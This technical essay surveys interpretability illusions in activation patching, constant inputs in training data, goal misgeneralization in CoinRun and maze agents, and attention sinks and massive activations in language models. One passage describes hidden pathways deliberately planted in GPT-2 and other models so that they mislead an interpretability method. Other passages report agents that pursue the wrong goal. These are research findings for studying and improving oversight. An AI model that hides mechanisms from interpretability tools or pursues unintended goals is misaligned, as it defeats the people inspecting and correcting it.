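The residual stream was Makelov and colleagues' successful control. Patching the whole state there and patching only the direction both reversed the average preference, and removing the disconnected part of the direction made little difference. The direction was also close to the one that the name-choosing components respond to most, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The disconnected part still had an effect of 13.9% because they defined it as the part that three important components do not respond to, and other components can still respond to it. They recommend searching in the residual stream because all the computation at a position passes through it.

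### Does the illusion depend on the coordinates?

We can describe the three-unit network differently by replacing h₁ and h₂ with

a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

The output is then √2a − √2b + h₃, which equals x − x + x on ordinary inputs. The supposedly illusory patch changes only the first x, from 1 to 5, so the output becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In these coordinates, a varies and affects the output, so the patch does not rely on a disconnected or dormant unit.

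Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue from this that the effect is a property of distributed representations and that "illusion" is the wrong word. (Atticus Geiger is also a co-author of the conference version of the paper they criticise.) They add that h₃, the obviously correct unit, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. By their calculation, the removal leaves only 20% of its effect and gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

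That 20% depends on using the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), without rescaling it to length 1. With the patching formula above, the output is 5, but it is also 5 for the illusory direction, because only one direction affects the output when a network has a single output. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this small network, although it can in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

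Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that the patch halved the preference, which is a large effect for one component, since three such components together would reverse it.

Makelov and colleagues anticipate the objection about coordinates and accept it for their three-unit example. For real models, they argue that a similar change of coordinates would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and that components such as attention heads and MLPs do recognisably different jobs. They also think it unlikely that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains strong signals that happen to cancel. They admit they have no definition of the true explanation, so these are arguments about plausibility. The result with random weights seems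 the most persuasive, because it shows that ordinary geometry alone can produce such directions.

### When part of a state does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 control, the direction had a larger effect than the entire residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, and the stored activation is 1 higher than the current one for h₁ and the same for h₂. Patching both units raises the output by 1. Patching a direction 22.5 degrees from h₁ towards h₂ raises it by 1.207, and patching the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. The two effects add up to 1, so the first is larger than the total only because it leaves out the perpendicular part, which lowers the output.

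If the output is just h₂, patching both units does nothing, but patching along the direction halfway between them raises the output by 0.5. This is the illusion from the three-unit network, where h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. The sum rule is exact for linear outputs, and Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that it holds approximately for small changes when outputs are nonlinear.

DAS usually trains its direction with a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to choose directions with a larger effect than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen language models. At the last state before the output, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, with medians from 1.64 to 3 times the whole-state effect. When they trained the direction to match the whole-state effect, the median gap was only 3%.

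In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to every learned effect and attributing any excess to the training objective. Where the whole state has no effect, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

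Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole state only measures size, so it doesn't settle whether the direction is illusory. Patching Makelov's control direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, while patching the misleading direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Whole-state patching also can't reveal dependence on a constant, because the constant is the same in both runs.

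### Activations outside their normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions create activations the network doesn't normally produce. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but others activate units that are normally inactive.

One of their examples uses a mean-difference patch, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations. One unit in the network computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). On the example's four ordinary states, the sum inside the ReLU is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit always outputs zero. After the patch, one state has activations (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the sum is 0.5. The network then switches from class B to class A, as the researcher hoped, but only because the patch activated this normally silent unit.

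The same patch can also have an effect that appears only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, an extra input can push the answer to a third class, C. This input must exceed 1.25 to turn the class B example into C without the patch, but 0.75 is enough with it. Tests with the input below 0.75 would miss this change.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger language models to measure how often DAS would use them. They set each pathway's threshold above the highest value reached on any test prompt, so the pathway stayed inactive and the models' answers didn't change. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal ranges, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a task where the model chooses "he" or "she" relied mainly on those pathways. The misleading patches tended to be closer to normal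 activations than the genuine ones, so being close to normal doesn't show that a patch is genuine.

A better test was to hold later units within their normal ranges and measure how much of the effect disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this test. But the test missed at least 97% of misleading successes when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also found a possible natural example in Qwen2.5-7B. When they excluded the most obvious directions from the search, 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task relied on units outside their normal ranges.

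These results are compatible with the many excess effects Tanyel and Ayvaz found. Liu and Chen looked for large effects that depend on unusual values in MLP units, but many of the excess effects were small, and much of the excess came from changes in attention.

### From interventions to new data

Mean ablation and whole-state patching show which variation across the tested inputs a network uses. A value that stays constant across them may have no effect in either test, yet change the output if it shifts in new data. Zero ablation and patches along dormant directions show that later layers would respond to a different value, but this predicts the network's behavior only if some input produces that value.

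In the three-unit network, h₂ is zero for every x, so no distribution shift could make the illusory patch happen naturally. But a new dataset can contain z = 4, even though z was constant in the training data. For silent units in a language model, we usually don't know which of these situations applies. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether any input alone can activate the hidden routes they found.

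The direct way to test how a model will respond to the shift is to change the input itself, or to patch in activations recorded on data from after the shift. At z = 4, the component 3z outputs 12. Patching this into a training example raises the unit's output by 3, the same as changing z to 4. Zero ablation changes the output by −9, and mean ablation changes it by 0. The test doesn't show whether the model's new output is correct, because the training data don't determine the correct output when z changes.

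## What happens when a constant input starts to vary

Varying z shows how a model responds to it. To know whether that response is wrong, we also need to know how much the right answer changes. Suppose the right answer rises by β whenever z rises by 1, and a linear model has a weight of w on z. The model fits all the training data, where z is always 3. If z then moves by δ, the model's output changes by wδ and the right answer changes by βδ, so the move adds an error of

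(w − β)δ.

The training procedure determines w, but β is a property of the quantity being predicted, and data with a single value of z contain no information about it. The table shows how much error is added when z rises from 3 to 4, for three true rules that produce the same training labels. One model has the weights that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero (w = 3, b = 1), and the other uses only its bias term (w = 0, b = 10).

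| True rule | β | Added error if w = 3 | Added error if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| x + 3z + 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| x − 2z + 16 | −2 | 5 | 2 |

Under the rule x + 10, z is irrelevant, but the output of the model with a weight of 3 still changes with z. Under x + 3z + 1, the output of the model with a weight of 0 stays the same when z changes, so it is wrong. If β is −2, the weight of 3 moves the output in the wrong direction, and the error is larger than the true change.

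It's much easier to check for an unwanted response than for a missing one. We can measure w just by running the model with a different z, but to measure β we need labelled examples with a new value of z, or knowledge of the subject.

If δ has mean μ and variance s² across the new data, the added mean squared error is (w − β)²(μ² + s²). A permanent rise of 1 therefore adds as much error as a fluctuation around the old value with a standard deviation of 1. The permanent rise is easier to correct, because it shifts every output by the same amount and a few new labels are enough to adjust the bias term. No single adjustment works for the fluctuation, because it shifts outputs by varying amounts.

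With several constant inputs, the errors add up. In the normalised MNIST digits, raising a first-layer unit's effective bias by 1 lowered the weight on each of the 67 constant pixels by 0.032. Full ink raises such a pixel from −0.42 to about 2.82, which lowers the unit's sum by about 0.1, so ten inked pixels cancel the whole increase in bias. The random starting weights on those ten pixels typically change the sum by only about 0.2, because they have different signs and partly cancel.

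### Should the weight be zero?

We can't conclude from the training data that a constant input has no effect on the right answer (β = 0), so we can't conclude that a good model should give it a weight of zero. A constant input can't help to tell training examples apart, and we can set its weight to zero without changing any training output, as long as we add the lost contribution to the bias term, but neither fact implies that β = 0.

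Sometimes we know the third premise is false. A car's stopping distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the grip of the tyres on the road and g is 9.8 m/s². Suppose all the training data come from dry roads with μ = 0.7. At 20 metres per second, the car stops in 29 metres. On snow with μ = 0.2 it needs 102 metres, but a model with a weight of zero on grip still predicts 29.

Data can fail to determine the sign of an effect even when the input varies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. In both training examples the user, Alice, takes a non-stop flight, and all the alternatives have a stop. Weights of −1, −5 and −3 explain her choices and match her real tastes. Weights of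 1, −5 and 2 explain them equally well, but they make the assistant choose expensive night flights. Weights of 0, −5 and 0 also fit, but they would make the assistant ignore the price, which is a milder mistake.

This suggests a weaker defence of zero. If our beliefs about β have mean m and variance v, the expected squared error for a move of 1 is

(w − m)² + v.

The best weight is therefore m, which is zero if we have no idea whether the effect is positive or negative. Zero is probably right for the corner of a scanned digit, but it is a poor guess for grip on a road, where we know the sign of the effect. No choice of weight removes v.

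### Units that switch on or off

The formula (w − β)δ is exact only for linear models. In a network, a constant input also helps to determine where each unit switches on. Take the unit

max(0, x + 3z − 8).

When z is 3, the sum inside is x + 1, so the unit is active whenever x is above −1. When z is 0, the unit is active only if x is above 8.

Suppose x in the running example follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. While z is 3, the unit is active on 84% of inputs. At z = 0 it is practically never active, so its output carries practically no information about x, even though the distribution of x hasn't changed. If z rises to 4, the threshold falls to −4 and the unit is active on nearly every input, where it computes the linear function x + 4.

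The size of the change in output now depends on x as well. When z falls from 3 to 0, a linear unit's output falls by 9 for every x. This unit's output doesn't change if x is below −1, falls by x + 1 if x is between −1 and 8, and falls by the full 9 only if x is above 8. Testing the change on one example can therefore be misleading about its effect on others. The drop to zero is realistic to test because a lot of software writes 0 when a reading is missing.

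### How far frozen weights can move the output

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove how strongly a whole network reacts when inputs that were always zero in training, and so have frozen weights, start to vary. They assume the following:

- The network computes u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ max(0, wₘ·x), with d inputs, m hidden units and no bias terms.
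- The first-layer weights start as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each output weight is 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed.
- Training uses gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for choosing between two classes, without weight decay.
- There are ℓ independent directions in which every training example is zero. A direction can be a single input, such as a blank pixel, or a combination, such as the difference between two inputs that are always equal.

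Take any input that is also zero in those directions, and suppose k hidden units are active on it. The part of the output's gradient that lies in the unused directions then has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2md)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random start.

The proof first rotates the inputs so that the unused directions become ℓ separate inputs, each always zero. The rotation doesn't affect the argument because the random starting weights have the same distribution in every direction. Training never changes the weights on these ℓ inputs, and those weights don't affect training or which units are active, so after training they are still independent random draws. The gradient along these inputs is the sum of the active units' weights on them, each multiplied by 1/√m or −1/√m. This sum is a random vector whose ℓ entries each have variance k/(md), so its squared length is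 close to kℓ/(md). A standard bound shows that the squared length is rarely less than half this value.

The raw MNIST digits have d = 784 and ℓ = 67. If half the hidden units are active, the bound is

√(0.5 × 67/(2 × 784)) ≈ 0.15,

and it holds with a probability of about 98%. The typical length is about 0.21. Only the fraction of active units matters, so making the network wider doesn't reduce the sensitivity.

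With brightness measured from 0 to 1, filling in all 67 pixels changes the output by about 0.2 in a typical network, because the pixels' effects partly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the output by about 0.7 by filling in only the pixels that raise it, which are about half of them. These estimates come from the gradient and assume that the same units stay active. Whether either change alters the predicted class depends on how far the output was from zero.

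Melamed and colleagues also prove that some change in the unused directions does flip the class, but this needs a much stronger condition:

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d).

The change to the input is in the direction of the sum of the frozen weight vectors of all units with negative output weights, minus the same sum for units with positive output weights. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular to each other, so moving in this direction raises the sums of the first group of units and lowers those of the second. The same direction works for every input with a positive output, and the opposite direction works for every input with a negative output.

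MNIST has too few blank pixels to meet the condition, which requires 258 unused directions with two hidden units and nearly 4,000 with ten hidden units and 10,000 inputs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a small change at that larger scale. If two of the ten units are active and have output weights that favour the other class, the change could be as long as 89 times the output, while an input with 6,000 used coordinates of about 1 has a length of only 77. In much larger problems, the guaranteed change becomes small relative to the input, because the input's length grows like √d while the output grows far more slowly. The theory therefore establishes that the output is sensitive to blank pixels, but doesn't guarantee that changing them will change the label.

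### Smaller starting weights and regularisation

If the starting weights have standard deviation s, the gradient in the unused directions is at most s√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability. For the MNIST figures, the usual starting weights give a limit of 0.29. Melamed and colleagues suggest s = 1/(d√2), which is about 40 times smaller than usual and lowers the limit to about 0.007.

L2 regularisation, the form of weight decay that adds a penalty to the loss, has a similar effect. Over T steps with step size η and penalty strength λ, it multiplies the limit by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a fortyfold reduction takes about 3,700 steps.

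The paper's experiments agree with its theorems. In one, seven training points lay on the line where two inputs are equal, so both inputs varied but their difference was always zero. After ordinary training, a small step away from the line was enough to change the predicted class. Dividing the starting weights by 3 or adding an L2 penalty moved the boundary between the classes much further from the points. A five-layer network behaved the same way, although the theorems cover only two-layer networks.

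They also attacked three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits compressed to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer meant an attacker needed a larger change to alter the label. But when the attack had to stay within the 32 dimensions, the starting weights made almost no difference, as we'd expect, because the data determine the weights in those directions.

The theorems don't cover an input fixed at a value other than zero. Smaller starting weights help less in that case, because they can't remove the part of the weight that training adds. Melamed and colleagues ran one experiment with an input fixed at 0.5, using a network with bias terms, and both remedies still moved the boundary away from the data. The network's 4,000 hidden units started with fairly large random weights, so the random part of the weights probably caused most of the problem.

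### Outputs that drift towards the average

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs tended to move towards a constant value, rather than varying arbitrarily as we might expect from the theorems above. This value, called the optimal constant solution, is the single output that gives the lowest average training loss if the input is ignored, such as the average label. Networks also tend to learn this solution first.

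Kang and colleagues trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on changed inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches instead of photographs, and reviews by different customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's average score is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if it can always tell them apart. The higher the score, the closer the models' outputs were to the constant answer. This pattern was fairly consistent across three loss functions.

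According to Kang and colleagues, the drift occurs because a trained layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which its training activations lie. Activations from unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, leaving mostly the contribution of the bias terms. When they replaced the signal in a late layer with zero, the network's output was close to the optimal constant solution.

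This drift doesn't always happen. On MNIST digits altered by an adversarial attack, the activations grew and the outputs moved away from the constant answer. In a model that estimates age from faces, blurring the pictures moved the predictions towards the average, but adding speckled noise raised them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model treated rough texture as wrinkles.

Drifting towards the average isn't always safe. In one experiment, a model received a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, choosing any fixed class earns −3.5 on average, so a model that predicts rewards declines more often as its predictions approach the average. An ordinary classifier's predictions drift too, but its training doesn't reward declining, so it keeps naming classes.

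The two papers study different changes to the input. Melamed and colleagues keep the familiar part of the input intact and look for the most damaging small change in the unused directions. Kang and colleagues mostly change the whole input without choosing a direction, and they average over many examples. The theorems would lead us to expect their exception for adversarial inputs.

Architecture also matters. Most of Kang's image models are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of first-layer weights across the whole image. A weight applied to a blank corner pixel is also applied to ink elsewhere, so the data determine its value. Melamed's networks have a separate weight for every pixel, so the data don't determine the weight for a pixel that is always blank.

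Kang's result gives little reassurance when one constant column in a table starts to vary. The other columns still resemble the training data, so there is no reason for their signal to shrink, and (w − β)δ or its nonlinear version is the better guide.

The drift also depends on where the network stores its constants. Suppose the signal from x disappears in the running example, leaving only wz + b. With w = 0 and b = 10, the output is 10, the average label, whatever z is. With w = 3 and b = 1, the output is 10 only while z is 3, and it falls to 1 if z drops to 0. A disguised bias in an early layer can therefore prevent the fallback to the average label that Kang and colleagues describe, if the same shift changes the constant input. The constants they measured were mostly the bias terms of late layers, which a change in the raw input can't alter.

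### CoinRun

In the best-known experiment on a fixed property of the training data, that property is the location of a goal. The experiment uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

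Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin at a random place they could reach. The agents were still good at avoiding obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

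They then checked what the agent was pursuing. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right. Another part, called the critic, estimates future reward, and it had learned to value the wall. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level and peaked just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them.

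When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably in testing, and higher percentages increased its reliability further.

### Is the coin a constant input?

Let C be 1 when the agent reaches the coin and E be 1 when it reaches the end of the level. In training, C − E is always 0, so it is an unvarying direction, like the sum of the columns for men and women, which is always 1. Neither the coin's pixels nor E is constant on its own. The coin appears and disappears as the view moves, and E predicts reward perfectly, which makes it more like a spurious correlation than a constant input.

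A linear model that predicts a reward of 10 from C and E must have weights that add up to 10, but the training levels don't determine the split. Gradient descent starting from zero would give each a weight of 5. The critic in CoinRun instead gave almost all the value to the end of the level. The linear theory explains why the training levels allow this split, but doesn't predict it. In the real game, the network has to detect both C and E from pixels, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn.

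With the random coins, C − E varies, but only in a few levels. How many of these levels training needs depends on the task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games with a similar ambiguity. Ordinary training failed in two of them until about 10% of the levels separated the right goal from the wrong one. In the third, 1% was enough.

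They also prove why training can fail when only a low percentage of levels distinguish the two goals. Suppose total reward is between 0 and 1 in every level, and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no bigger than ε, then it can stop with that agent. Training that seeks out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward worked at lower percentages.

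### Replications and related experiments

Other groups have reproduced the basic result. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged over ten random starts. Their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was apparently collecting coins only by bumping into them. When they placed the training coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to find coins throughout the level. They moved the coin in steps of 10%, so about two-thirds of those training levels had a coin short of the end. That share is much larger than 2%, although the coins moved a shorter distance.

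Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels of *CoinRun*. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a program that moved right with random jumps got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the coin was in view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

They then used a proprietary method from their own company, Aligned AI, which generates two possible goals from unrewarded footage of the new levels. When a person chose between the goals, supplying the information that the training rewards had left out, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. When the agent pursued both goals at once, without human input, it got the coin 65.42% of the time.

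An agent's behaviour when a fixed property changes also depends on its network and training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then put them in mazes with two other objects. Nothing in training determined which object to choose, but a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of new pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and habits from one training goal persisted after training on another.

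Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in a similar test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so we can't assume that agents generally favour shape over colour.

A fixed goal can also cause a simpler failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests that a person can read. The agent trained with the goal and the lava in fixed places. It solved that layout, but its tree showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The work calls this goal misgeneralization, but unlike the CoinRun agent, this one arguably lost its skill as well.

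### Deployed systems

CoinRun is an artificial game, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a deployed model failing because a field that had been constant in training began to vary. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because companies seldom publish the cause of a bad prediction, and an engineer might record the cause only as a change in the data.

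The closest published cases belong to the wider problem of training data that differs from the data in use. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) lists four data-collection errors that its authors had met in practice, and simulates them with data from the news site MSN. In one, a feature that is available in training is missing when the system makes a decision, for example because a database fails. Across the four errors, performance estimated from training differed from performance in testing by a factor of 1.2 to 8.7.

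The missing feature is the opposite of a constant input that starts to vary, because it varies in training and then stops. It also differs in that the training data determine its weight and that ordinary tests of feature importance would show that the model depends on it.

*USDB* (2026), which describes a storage system at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reports that recommendation models often improve in offline tests but do worse with real users. A major cause is that the record of a user's behaviour differs between training and use, partly because some events arrive late. Here too, the inputs already varied during training.

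The simulated engine data would allow a direct test. One could train two networks on FD001, one with all 21 sensors and one without the constant columns, and run both on FD002. Both networks would face the new operating conditions, so the difference in their errors, averaged over many random starts, would show how much harm the constant columns do.

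## Constant tokens and activations in language models

In a controlled comparison, researchers trained one language model with the same special token at the start of every text and a matching model with various tokens in that position. Removing the special token at test time ruined the first model's predictions but barely changed the second's. Language models also have activations that stay almost constant across texts, and their vocabularies include tokens that never occur in training.

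### Attention and the first token

A transformer moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each token, a head computes three lists of numbers from the current activations: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares its query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, which gives each of these tokens a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

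weight of token j = e^(score of j) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all these tokens).

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Since the weights always add up to 1, some tokens must receive weight even if no earlier token is relevant.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named tokens that collect this spare attention, although they carry little content, "attention sinks". The sink is usually the first token, which the paper explains by the fact that all the other tokens can see it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that in the largest Llama 3.1 model, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token.

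Many developers put a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of each text. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the first token attends only to itself. If it's the same token in every text, its activations at every layer are also the same. Every head therefore gets a fixed key and value from it, and these are constant inputs in the strict sense. A head could instead store that key and value as learned parameters and compute the same outputs without the token.

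The fixed value isn't quite a bias term, because its weight changes from token to token. If a is the weight on the first token and v₀ is its value, then

head output = a × v₀ + (1 − a) × (weighted average of the other values).

Suppose the first token scores 4 and three others score 0. The first token gets 94.8% of the attention and the others get 1.7% each. Without the first token, the others get 33.3% each, about 19 times as much, so later layers receive far more of these tokens' content than in training.

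Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to save memory on long texts. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that kept only the latest 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 5,158. (Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 5 is equivalent to choosing between five equally likely tokens.) When the model kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

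### Removing a token that always came first

Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, using several ways of packing the text. The usual method joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length, here 2,048 tokens, so most sequences start partway through a document, with an arbitrary first token. In some runs, Barbero and colleagues instead put the beginning-of-sequence token at the start of every sequence. They also varied whether tokens could attend to earlier documents in the same sequence.

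They tested each model on 100 validation texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The sink measure in the table is the percentage of attention heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3.

| Tokens could attend to | Beginning-of-sequence token in training | Token in front at test | Sink measure | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | None, only end-of-document markers | Yes (the marker) | 65.10% | 2.69 |
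| Whole sequence | None, only end-of-document markers | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Whole sequence | Always first | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Whole sequence | Always first | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Own document | None, only end-of-document markers | No | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Own document | Before each document | Yes | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Own document | Before each document | No | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Own document and first token | Always first | Yes | 90.56% | 2.67 |
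| Own document and first token | Always first | No | 0.00% | 7.78 |

A rise in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 means the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130 on average. The first four rows show that this happened because the token had been constant. Both models have the same design, size and amount of training data. Both were trained with the special token used in the test, and the test removes it from the front for both. The main difference is whether the first position varied in training. With the token in place, both models have a loss of 2.69, so an ordinary validation set, which would include the token, wouldn't reveal the difference.

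A model does not necessarily come to depend on a token that is often at the front. In the run with the token before each document, it was often the first token visible, but sequences that started partway through a document would have lacked it. Removing it raised the loss by only 0.01. When the first token varied, the models formed a sink on whatever token was there, whereas the models with a fixed first token formed one only on that token.

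Xiao and colleagues had seen the same contrast in two models with 160 million parameters. They trained the first with an extra learned token in front of every text and the second without it. On a long book, dropping the extra token from memory raised the first model's perplexity from 18.01 to 1,235, while dropping the first token raised the second model's from 18.49 to 27.87. The loss rose by about 4.2 and 0.4, respectively.

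### Released models without the token

Removing the beginning-of-sequence token affects some released models much less. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed it from four models and measured the loss on texts of up to 64 tokens. The loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.22 to 3.32 for Llama 3.2 1B, but fell from 2.44 to 2.39 for Mistral 7B. Adding copies of the token increased the loss more than removing it did. With eight copies at the front, the loss was 2.93 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.91 for Mistral 7B.

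In the Llama models, removing the token weakened the sink only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the sink measure for Llama 3.1 8B was 95.39% with the token and 95.35% without it. Peng and colleagues explain how the model can recognise the first position whatever token is there. The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is a single value, while every other token's output is an average of several. Averaging shortens a list of numbers when its members point in different directions. If all the values have length 1 and each has a cosine similarity of r to a shared direction, the expected squared length of the output is

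r² + (1 − r²)(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the attention weights. For the first token the only weight is 1, so the length is 1. With r = 0.5 and attention spread evenly over 16 tokens, the length is only about 0.54. The measurements in Llama 3.1 8B show a similar decline, from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the 65th. The next blocks of ordinary units amplify this difference into a large activation that points in nearly the same direction for every text. The model can therefore produce its own constant when the special token is missing.

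Mistral 7B doesn't do this. Its sink measure fell from 87.45% to 1.87% without the token, yet its predictions got slightly better. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens in a long text can't attend to the first one, so the model needed another way to do what the sink does. The tests used 64-token texts, so they don't establish how the model performs on longer ones.

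These results are compatible with the collapse in Barbero's small models, because a model's beginning-of-sequence token may not have come first in every training sequence. According to Xiao and colleagues, Llama 2's developers added the token before cutting the text into sequences, so the first token of a sequence was mostly random. To find out whether a released model depends on the token, we'd have to know how its developers packed the data, or remove the token and measure the loss.

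### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations in language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the typical size is about 0.2, but the two largest activations average 2,557 and −1,507. They appear only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, always in the same two places in the token's list of activations.

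These activations are also nearly constant. Across 100 texts, the largest one had a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of its mean. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the standard deviation was about 1% of the mean. The early layers produced this constancy from varying inputs rather than from a fixed token, since the texts started with different words.

Sun and colleagues then ablated these activations at the layer where they first appear, setting them to zero or to their mean.

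| Model and change | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B, set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B, set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that the massive activations work as bias terms, because the model depends on them but not on their small variations.

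This happens because of normalisation, which divides a token's activations by their root mean square before each attention layer. Suppose a token has activations of 2,557 and −1,507, and the other 4,094 are about 0.2. The root mean square is about 46, so after normalisation the two large values are about 55 and −32 and the others are about 0.004. The token is then almost indistinguishable from any other with the same two large values. Its key and value are therefore nearly the same in every text, other tokens give it most of their attention, and it adds nearly the same vector to each of them.

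If a model creates massive activations because it lacks a suitable bias term, adding one should make them unnecessary. Sun and colleagues added a learned key and value to every attention head of a small GPT-2 model and trained it from scratch. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 of the same size.

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both experiments on more models, with the beginning-of-sequence token in place. Setting the massive activations to their means was harmless throughout. Setting them to zero had very different effects on perplexity:

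| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

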